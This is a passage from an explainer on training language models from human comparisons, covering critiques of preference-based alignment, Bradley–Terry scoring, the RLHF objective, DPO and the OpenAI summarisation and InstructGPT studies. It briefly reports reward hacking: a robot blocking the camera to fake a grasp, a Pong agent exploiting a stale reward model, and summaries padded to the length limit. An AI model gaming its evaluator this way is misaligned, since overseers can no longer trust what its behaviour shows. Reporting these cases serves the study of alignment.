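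Sometimes there may be no best answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, yet not find them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country would decide the choice, but it may well not.

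If an annotator had to choose between the two countries, the label would not show that the countries were incomparable. When options are incomparable, a reply that explains what someone would give up by choosing each one may be better than a recommendation of either.

### The case for preferences

Preferences are still useful despite these difficulties. People can often choose between two poems without being able to state a rule for their choice. Coyne reports that researchers consider RLHF particularly useful for such intuitions, which are easy to collect and hard to formalise. Developers also need tens of thousands of judgements from annotators, and choosing between two answers takes little effort.

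On this view, a preference is a workable proxy for quality. This is plausible when users can tell whether an answer serves them, but weak for something like the medicine dose. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the use of preferences, accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. In these tasks, people usually know how they would trade quality against cost, or correctness against length.

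Some researchers make the stronger claim that satisfying preferences is the goal itself. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who favour aligning AI with human preferences. The technical argument for combining many people's preferences rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It makes four assumptions:

- Each person's preferences are consistent enough to represent as maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a numerical value for each outcome.
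- The AI system's preferences are consistent in the same way.
- Everyone has the same beliefs about the facts.
- If every person prefers one outcome to another, so does the system.

The system's utility $U$ for an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, U_i(x),$$

where $U_i$ is the utility of person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that person receives.

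This strong conclusion follows from assumptions that look mild, but it isn't enough to decide what to do with preference pairs. The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. It also assumes that each person can compare every pair of outcomes, which the would-be emigrant cannot do. The utilities in the formula concern how outcomes affect people, whereas annotators usually judge answers to somebody else's question.

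Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate this last gap with a hypothetical survey in which developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the replies gives an estimate of how much users would enjoy the stories, but it leaves out the writers' claims.

### Judging an answer by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally to treating preferences as basic. People base their preferences on reasons, which draw on richer concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and humour. A model that learns people's choices but not their reasons may generalise to new situations in ways that people would reject.

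Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers misdescribe their own data. Annotators who judge how well an answer follows the user's instructions are applying a standard for the task, not reporting what they would like for themselves. A meat-eater, for example, can recognise an excellent vegan recipe without wanting to eat the dish. The researchers call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement, and they conclude that RLHF already aligns models with such standards rather than with anyone's preferences. This describes InstructGPT well, since its annotators worked from detailed instructions. It fits less well when a website asks its users which of two answers they like.

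*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that a model trained on preference data keeps to the preferences annotators had when the developer collected the data, even as its users and the world change.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with the norms of its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would:

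- recognise that it may not know what the user wants;
- help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best;
- give weight to the user's values as well as the immediate request;
- respect the preferences and values of other people.

This gives annotators a better question. Many would choose the finished essay if asked which reply they would rather receive at ten in the evening, but the same people might choose the outline if asked which reply a good tutor would give.

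But the ideal includes no rule for when its parts conflict. Respect for the student's choices counts in favour of writing the essay, while her wish to learn and fairness to her classmates count against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of norms, and think society will have to decide collectively. They also expect to train assistants on people's judgements of how an ideal assistant would behave. Developers would therefore still need human judgement, and probably comparisons too, but they would have to state the standard openly before asking anyone to choose.

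### Standards that override preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences describe people's values poorly. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that preferences would be a bad target even if they described those values perfectly, because many widely held values do harm.

One proposal is that the system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only with answers that are accurate, honest and lawful. It may not violate these constraints to give a more useful or preferred answer, and if no answer satisfies all of them, it should refuse. For example, a model may write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial.

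The same rule forbids lies meant to help. Overstating a treatment's benefits might make a patient more likely to stick to it, and a system trained only on health outcomes could learn to do this. Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint so that a good outcome can't justify a lie.

Their evidence about harmful values is uneven. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, which is evidence of what people endorse. They also cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in four Arab countries said that getting a job through personal connections was common, but this shows how widespread people think the practice is, not whether they approve of it. Neither figure shows which chatbot answers annotators would choose. The case for a floor does not depend on these surveys, though, because the medicine dose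 example already shows that a majority can prefer a bad answer.

One objection is that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their position comes from a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be tested without relying on popular opinion. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence by the outcomes of advice, honesty by whether a system's statements match its own probability estimates, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

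This works best for accuracy. Competence has to be judged against a goal, and Kazeev and Phan use the user's goal, so the assessment again depends on what the user wants. Advice that gets the student through tonight's deadline may be poor advice for learning history. Predictable application is also a weak test of a law, because a government can apply a cruel law consistently to everyone. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem, but judging a law unjust requires some standard beyond predictability.

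Kazeev and Phan also make a concession on honesty. They would set the assistant's standard of integrity above that of the surrounding society but short of absolute, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch. The strictness of the floor therefore depends partly on what users will tolerate.

Kazeev and Phan also reject negotiated norms as a substitute for the floor, because people who think bribery is acceptable might negotiate norms that permit it. Somebody still has to write the floor, and they would have developers publish it with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want developers to state their standards openly, but the two groups disagree about whether an agreement between the people affected could remove honesty or lawfulness from the floor.

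Beyond their minimum constraints, Kazeev and Phan leave plenty of room for people and cultures to differ, for example on how far career advice should put family before personal ambition. The constraints rule out the wrong dose and the invented testimonial, but both birthday poems meet them, and the grandmother can still decide which is better.

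## How does a set of comparisons become a training target?

Gradient descent needs a number to increase or decrease, but a preference pair records only that one answer beat another. Developers therefore usually turn many choices into a score for each answer, then turn the scores into the probabilities that the model should give to the answers. Psychologists worked out a way to turn choices into scores almost a century ago.

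### Why people choose instead of giving marks

If annotators marked each answer out of ten, developers would have numbers straight away. But one annotator may give a seven where another would give a five, and an annotator who has just read a terrible answer may mark the next one generously.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out an alternative in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the fact that a judge who compares the same two handwriting specimens twice may choose differently, because the excellence she perceives in each one fluctuates around a typical value. These fluctuations often reverse the order of specimens that are close in quality, but rarely of those that are far apart. The share of comparisons that a specimen wins therefore shows how far it is above the other.

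In the simplest version of the law, perceived quality fluctuates by the same amount $\sigma_0$ for every specimen. The distance between the typical values $S_1$ and $S_2$ is then

$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_0\, x_{12},$$

where $x_{12}$ is the point on a standard normal curve that has the first specimen's share of wins below it. A specimen that wins half the time is level with the other. One that wins 80% of the time has $x_{12} = 0.84$, so it is about 1.2 fluctuations ahead.

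Thurstone also noted that a judge in a generous mood may see more excellence than usual in both specimens. Any marks she gave would be too high, but she would probably still choose the same specimen.

Thurstone's 1927 paper shows how to build a scale from choices, but it doesn't test choices against ratings. *Comparative Separation* (2026) is therefore too generous in crediting his law with establishing that people are more reliable when they compare things than when they rate them. According to *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), comparison is gaining attention in education as an alternative to marking, with teachers picking the better of two pieces of student work.

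*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. The paper reports that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robotics tasks, but presents this as an observation from running the experiments, not as a measured result.

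One experiment tested whether comparisons are as useful as scores for training. A program supplied either the exact score of each video clip, which no annotator could give, or the choice between clips that those scores implied. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

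### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

In the best-known experiment from that project, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) called the task "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Nobody could easily show Hopper how to do a backflip, because no person has a body like Hopper's, and it is hard to write a formula for a good one. But almost anyone can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

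Hopper began by moving at random. The software showed a person two clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and the person chose the one closer to a backflip. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained Hopper to move in ways that the network scored highly. The software then showed the person new pairs of clips, favouring those whose winner was hard to predict.

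After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright. It had practised for about 70 simulated hours, and the person had watched at most one of them. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced backflips that OpenAI considered a lot less elegant.

DeepMind (2017), which ran the project with OpenAI, cited the backflip as an example of what a non-expert might teach in as little as 30 minutes. But the researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves. The experiment is good evidence that people can teach a behaviour by judging it, but weaker evidence that any annotator could.

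The judge also has to see what really happened. In another task, a robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

### From choices to scores

To predict people's choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The model assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

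$$\Pr(y_1 \succ_x y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely each is to win.

The earlier example had three kinds of answer to the user who can't sleep before an interview: generic tips (A), an essay on sleep (B), and two useful steps with some reassurance (C). Suppose judges prefer C to A 80% of the time and B to A 60% of the time. The odds of C beating A are 80 to 20, so $e^r$ must be four times as large for C as for A. The odds of B beating A are 60 to 40, so $e^r$ must be 1.5 times as large for B as for A. If we set A's score to 0, B's score is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ and C's is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

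Nobody has compared C with B yet, but the model predicts that C would win $4/(4 + 1.5)$, or 73%, of the time. Thurstone's simplest formula gives 72% because it assumes a slightly different shape for the fluctuations.

The prediction could be wrong. If judges chose C over B only half the time, no three scores would fit all three results exactly. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but said it came with checks of internal consistency, such as this one. The check matters most when judges want different things. Thurstone warned against applying his method to a group split by prejudices for or against some feature of a specimen.

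In practice, most pairs have only one label and a new prompt has none, so a developer can't work out the odds for each pair. Instead, the developer trains a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs by taking an SFT model and adding a layer that outputs a single number. Training then lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big],$$

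where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all preference pairs. The loss is small when the reward model gives the preferred answer a much higher score than the rejected one, and large when it gives it a much lower score.

Here is how this works for C and A, when C wins 80% of the comparisons.

| Score of C minus score of A | Predicted chance that C wins | Loss when C wins | Loss when A wins | Average loss |
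|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.65 |

The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of winning matches the actual share of wins. The comparisons that A wins stop the gap from growing further.

If C won every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so nothing would limit the gap. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes however obvious the choice is, so the predicted chance of a clip winning can never exceed 95%. Their judges could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a win for each. If the judges said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair.

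### Only differences in score count

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it was for InstructGPT's reward model. Thurstone could also set the zero point anywhere in 1927, and he chose one specimen.

*Direct Preference Optimization* points out that adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss, even if that number differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about sleep and 1 for an answer about medicine therefore doesn't show that the answer about sleep is better. Annotators only compared answers to the same prompt, so the data doesn't determine how scores for different prompts relate.

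The next stage doesn't need to compare answers across prompts, because it only moves probability between answers to the same prompt. Adding the same number to all of those answers' scores therefore doesn't change which model is best either.

### From scores to probabilities

The simplest way to use the scores would be to train the language model to get the highest score it can. It would then always give answer C to the interview question, whether C beat B 73% of the time or only 51%. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that training for reward alone inevitably collapses the model's distribution in this way.

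A high score can also be misleading, because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those that people compared. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies became very long. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

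Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Write $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the probabilities of the reference model and $p_\theta$ for those of the model in training. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

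The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, as the annotators did. Its average score is 0.26, and its penalty is zero. A model that always gave C would score 1.39, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$. With $\beta = 1$, its total would be $1.39 - 2.30 = -0.91$, which is worse than the reference model's 0.26.

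The best model lies somewhere in between, and a short calculation shows where. For a single prompt, write out the KL divergence and put both terms under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the score can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}\right].$$

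This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator don't add up to one. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum over every possible answer. Dividing each of them by $Z(x)$ gives a proper set of probabilities,

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*) - \ln Z(x)$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reference model and the scores. The KL divergence is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the best model is $p^*$ itself.

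Each answer's target probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes this as Bayesian inference, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. The reference model serves as the original belief and the scores as the evidence.

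This formula is the training target, but nobody can compute it directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. RLHF instead has the model generate answers and adjusts its probabilities according to each answer's score minus the penalty. Developers commonly do this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

### How much β changes the answers

The interview question has only three kinds of answer, so we can work out the target by hand. With $\beta = 1$, we multiply the reference model's 60/30/10 by 1, 1.5 and 4 to get 60, 45 and 40, or 41%, 31% and 28% after rescaling. Each halving of $\beta$ squares the multipliers.

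| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 41% | 31% | 28% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 21% | 23% | 56% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 2% | 5% | 92% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | Under 0.01% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The judges' choices are the same in every row. With $\beta = 1$, the model still gives the generic tips most often, although judges usually prefer each of the other two answers. With $\beta = 0.25$, it gives C more than nine times in ten. The developer chooses $\beta$, and so decides how close the model comes to always giving an answer that judges often prefer.

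The value in the last row is a realistic one. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, describe 0.1 as a common default for DPO. At that setting, even a slight preference has a large effect. If the reference model gave two answers equally often and judges preferred one of them 55% of the time, the target would give that one 88% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow in this way when the penalty is weak. (They write the penalty with $1/\beta$ where most papers write $\beta$, so in their formulas a larger $\beta$ moves the model further.)

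In practice, training may stop well short of the target, so a developer can also limit how much the model changes by stopping early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that compared early stopping with an explicit KL penalty at the same KL distance from the starting model. The penalty led to a higher score from the reward model, but no more of the true reward that the score was supposed to estimate. This is some reason to doubt that the penalty has a special benefit, but the distance from the starting model matters under either approach.

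### Training without a separate reward model

The formula for the target also works in reverse. If we know how much training has changed the probability of each answer, we can work out which scores would have justified the change. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The awkward quantity $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

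$$\Pr(y_1 \succ_x y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{p^*(y_1 \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{p^*(y_2 \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

We can check this against the interview example with $\beta = 0.5$. C rises from 10% to 55.7%, a factor of 5.57, while A falls from 60% to 20.9%, a factor of 0.348. C's factor is 16 times A's, and $0.5 \times \ln 16 = 1.39$. This matches the score gap we started with, so it gives the same 80%.

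*Direct Preference Optimization* puts the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ and fits it to the preference pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the reward-model loss, except that each answer's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed from $p_{\text{ref}}$. The language model therefore also serves as its own reward model, and the comparison with $p_{\text{ref}}$ includes the KL penalty.

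Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is stronger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Suppose C beats A in 80% of comparisons, and the model's implied scores predict this. Each comparison that C wins pushes with a weight of 0.2, and each one that A wins pushes the other way with a weight of 0.8. Since C wins four times as often, the pushes cancel and the probabilities settle. In experiments without these weights, the model could degenerate.

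According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO is much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable to train. The two have the same target if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and training finds the exact optimum. With limited data, they can produce different models. In RLHF, the reward model scores new answers as the language model produces them, while standard DPO learns only from the answers already in the dataset.

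### What comparisons add and what they leave out

SFT could not have moved the model away from the generic tips (A), because most annotators wrote them. Comparisons supply evidence against A, and with $\beta = 0.25$, A's share of answers falls from 60% to 2%. This evidence seems to matter in practice, since further SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve the model in the DPO experiments on Reddit summaries.

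Comparisons can also rank an answer above the best demonstration. Suppose the model can write a fourth answer, D, which no annotator wrote and which judges would prefer to C 80% of the time. Its $e^r$ is 16, so a reward model that predicts judges' preferences could rank it first. But the target multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer. If D's probability is one in a million, D still makes up only about 0.2% of answers with $\beta = 0.25$, though it would make up 91% with $\beta = 0.1$. Even then, training that samples answers would probably not come across D, and an answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

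A label records which answer was preferred but not why, so the reward model may be able to fit the same labels in more than one way. If C's winning answers were both shorter and more reassuring than the others, the model could fit the data by rewarding either quality. Which one it rewarded would affect how it scored a long, reassuring answer.

Comparisons also don't record how much better the winner was. The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap from how often an answer wins, but two pairs with the same win rate can have different gaps. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three specimens of increasing quality, where the second beat the first 71% of the time and the third beat the second equally often. One gap in quality was still 50% larger than the other, because the judges' perceptions varied more for some specimens than for others. Imai and colleagues try to allow for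 this by letting the strength of preference vary between comparisons during training, but they still have to infer that strength from which answer won.

The scores also can't show that both answers are bad. If A and C both recommended borrowing a friend's sleeping pills and C won 80% of the time, training would make C more common. Judges in the robot experiments could mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, but they could not mark both as bad.

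## Do comparisons teach more than demonstrations, and why?

In the interview example, comparisons moved a model from generic sleep tips to the answer judges like best. Two OpenAI experiments, published in 2020 and 2022, tested whether something similar happens with real models and annotators. Both found a large improvement over SFT. The models are old now, but researchers still disagree about what caused the improvement.

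### Reddit summaries, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues started with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the poster. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers trained supervised models on roughly 95% of these summaries, then used the models to write new summaries for annotators to compare.

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare summaries. Before reading a post, an annotator wrote down what each of its two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you have read the post. The annotator then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers ran RLHF several times as the comparisons came in, and sent some of the new models' summaries to the annotators. By the end they had 64,832 comparisons.

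Annotators compared each model's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The figure was about 70% for a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters.

Annotators tended to like longer summaries, and the feedback-trained models learned to write up to the length limit. Adjusting for length lowers the 70% to about 65%. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains only about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model and a supervised model of the same size.

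Annotators also rated summaries on a seven-point scale. They gave the larger feedback-trained model's summaries the top score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model's and 23% for those written by the posts' authors. The feedback-trained model also did better on accuracy, coherence and coverage. It improved most on coverage, which also benefits most from extra length.

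The improvement carried over to news articles, although none of the feedback concerned news. The feedback-trained model clearly beat the supervised Reddit model on these articles and did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. This suggests that the comparisons taught it something about summarising in general. However, the news summaries were poor examples, so it is fairly easy to do almost as well as a model that imitates them.

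### InstructGPT, 2022

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues moved from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, including stories, brainstorming and questions. About 40 annotators wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, though pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. Reinforcement learning then used about 31,000 prompts that needed no annotation, because the reward model scored the answers.

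The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time (±2 points). If the last stage of training had made no difference, the rate would have been 50%.

Most of the other well-known results compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, so they combine the effects of SFT and preference training. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information from the text provided.

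The last stage did not improve everything. On prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, the SFT model was the least toxic model tested, although people liked its continuations least. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers had to mix pretraining text back in to recover most of the loss.

### The extra human work

In both experiments, the model trained on preferences had also received more human work than the model it beat.

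| | Reddit summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 117,000, by the posts' authors | About 13,000, mostly by paid annotators |
| Comparisons | 64,832 pairs | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| Main result | 61% against 43%, each measured against the authors' summaries | 73% against the SFT model |
| Missing baseline | SFT with the same annotator time spent on demonstrations | The same |

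The problem is worse in the Reddit experiment, where the two kinds of data differed in care as well as quantity. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written casually and without pay, while the comparisons came from annotators whom the researchers had trained, monitored and sometimes fired. Any advantage of comparisons over demonstrations in this experiment could therefore come partly from the annotators' greater care.

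A fairer test would have had the same annotators spend the same time writing excellent summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say this was prohibitively expensive, since collecting the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours. Those summaries might have made a strong baseline, because an annotator has to read the post either way, and writing 40 tokens may not take much longer than comparing two summaries. The same hours could perhaps have produced tens of thousands of good demonstrations.

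InstructGPT is a cleaner case because the same team wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. But the final model was trained using rankings for 33,000 prompts as well as the demonstrations, and training it took about twelve times as much computing as training the SFT model. On the other hand, Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the SFT model to keep, so the comparisons had already helped the baseline a little.

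Some evidence suggests that more demonstrations would not have closed the gap. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 models on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both models won less than 30% of comparisons against the SFT model, so having many examples does not help much if they are the wrong kind. The SLiC-HF experiments are more direct evidence because they used the same human preferences in different ways. Further SFT on the preferred summaries helped far less than training on the contrast between better and worse ones.

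Comparisons would therefore probably keep some of their advantage at equal cost, at least when the available demonstrations are mediocre. Neither of OpenAI's experiments shows how much. Stiennon and colleagues predicted, more narrowly, that learning from comparisons would scale better to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a long time to write.

### Two routes to the same model

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explore how comparisons might help by asking why RLHF usually does better than direct methods such as DPO, even when both start with the same comparisons.

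This is odd because no person judges the new answers that the language model writes during RLHF. The reward model scores them, and everything it encodes about people's preferences comes from the original comparisons. Processing data cannot add information about whatever produced it, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. Training through a reward model can therefore lose some of the comparisons' information about what people want, but it can't add to it.

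Swamy and colleagues make the puzzle more precise with a proof. The simplest case has no reference model, and each answer's score is the logarithm of its probability, $r(x, y) = \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Direct training picks the language model $\hat{p}$ whose scores best predict people's choices, while RLHF picks the reward model $\hat{r}$ that best predicts them.

Now suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same sets of scores as the language model. Both searches then minimise the same loss over the same possibilities, so they find the same scores, and $\hat{r} = \ln \hat{p}$. RLHF's next step is to look for the language model with the highest average score, plus a bonus for varied answers that takes the place of the KL penalty. As before, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat{r}}$:

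$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(x, y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat{r}(x, y')}} = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \hat{p}(y' \mid x)} = \hat{p}(y \mid x).$$

The sum in the denominator is one because $\hat{p}$ is already a set of probabilities. RLHF therefore takes more steps to reach the same model that direct training reaches in one. This holds for any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover. A similar result holds with a reference model, as long as the language model can represent the best solution.

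The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the two kinds of model can represent the same scores. The second assumption is close to normal practice, since developers often build a reward model by replacing the last layer of the language model. If RLHF still does better, at least one of the proof's assumptions must fail in practice.

### A controlled version of the comparison

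Swamy and colleagues ran their experiments on the Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used DPO throughout, whereas earlier studies had often compared DPO with PPO, which changes the training algorithm as well as the data.

The "offline" version was ordinary DPO on the human comparisons. In the "online" version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post and a reward model ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new preference pair for DPO. The reward model had started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human comparisons as offline DPO. Both versions used the same settings and number of training steps.

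Online training still did better when GPT-4o was the judge. In a test with different amounts of human data, its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher throughout. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements. It helped more than a second pass of offline DPO. To check that they had not merely trained the models to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly, the researchers calculated how well the models met the training objective. The online round improved that as well.

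### Explanations that fall short

One explanation is that a model learns more from its own answers than from other models' answers. Tang and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024 after ruling out other possibilities. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why a model would learn more from its own answers. The labels on the new answers come from a reward model trained on the old ones, and in principle one could calculate the best language model for a given reward model without generating any answers.

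Offline training may also be worse at keeping the model close to the reference model. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs comparisons covering a wider range of answers to do this reliably. But adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not completely close the gap, and some methods without one also perform well.

Extra answers might instead make it easier to find a good model, even if they contain no new information. Filling in a few more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, although the original numbers already determined the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding generated answers for more prompts, which nearly tripled the online training data but barely changed the win rate.

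Another explanation is that reward models might make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset of only the SFT model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. With this dataset, a round of online training after offline DPO still helped.

However, online training that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO on this narrower dataset. Swamy and colleagues expected this, because both methods were now learning from the SFT model's own summaries and differed mainly in who had labelled them. But we would also expect it if much of online training's usual advantage came from training on the model's own answers. The experiment is evidence against the breadth of the data as a full explanation, and it leaves the first explanation more plausible than the information-theoretic objection suggests.

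The last rival explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers, and the tests supported it. A separate reward model predicted held-out human choices better than the scores implied by a DPO model did, and it was better at picking the best of many new summaries. But both models were trained on the same comparisons and started from the same SFT model, so the difference in their accuracy also needs explaining.

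### A judge can be simpler than a writer

Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Computer scientists think many problems have such a gap. For example, checking that a completed timetable has no clashes is much easier than drawing one up.

The researchers use a maze to illustrate how this affects learning. To judge a route, you only need to check that it reaches the exit without going through a wall. To find a route from anywhere in the maze, you need to know which way to turn at every point. A few examples of good and bad routes could be enough to teach the rule for judging routes, but learning every turn takes examples from all over the maze.

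A language model faces the same problem because it writes one token at a time. Suppose a judge gives a summary a score of 2 if it mentions what the poster wants to know, and 0 otherwise. One opening word can lead to three summaries, of which one mentions the question. Another can also lead to three, of which two do. To work out how attractive an opening is, we add up $e^r$ for every summary it could lead to:

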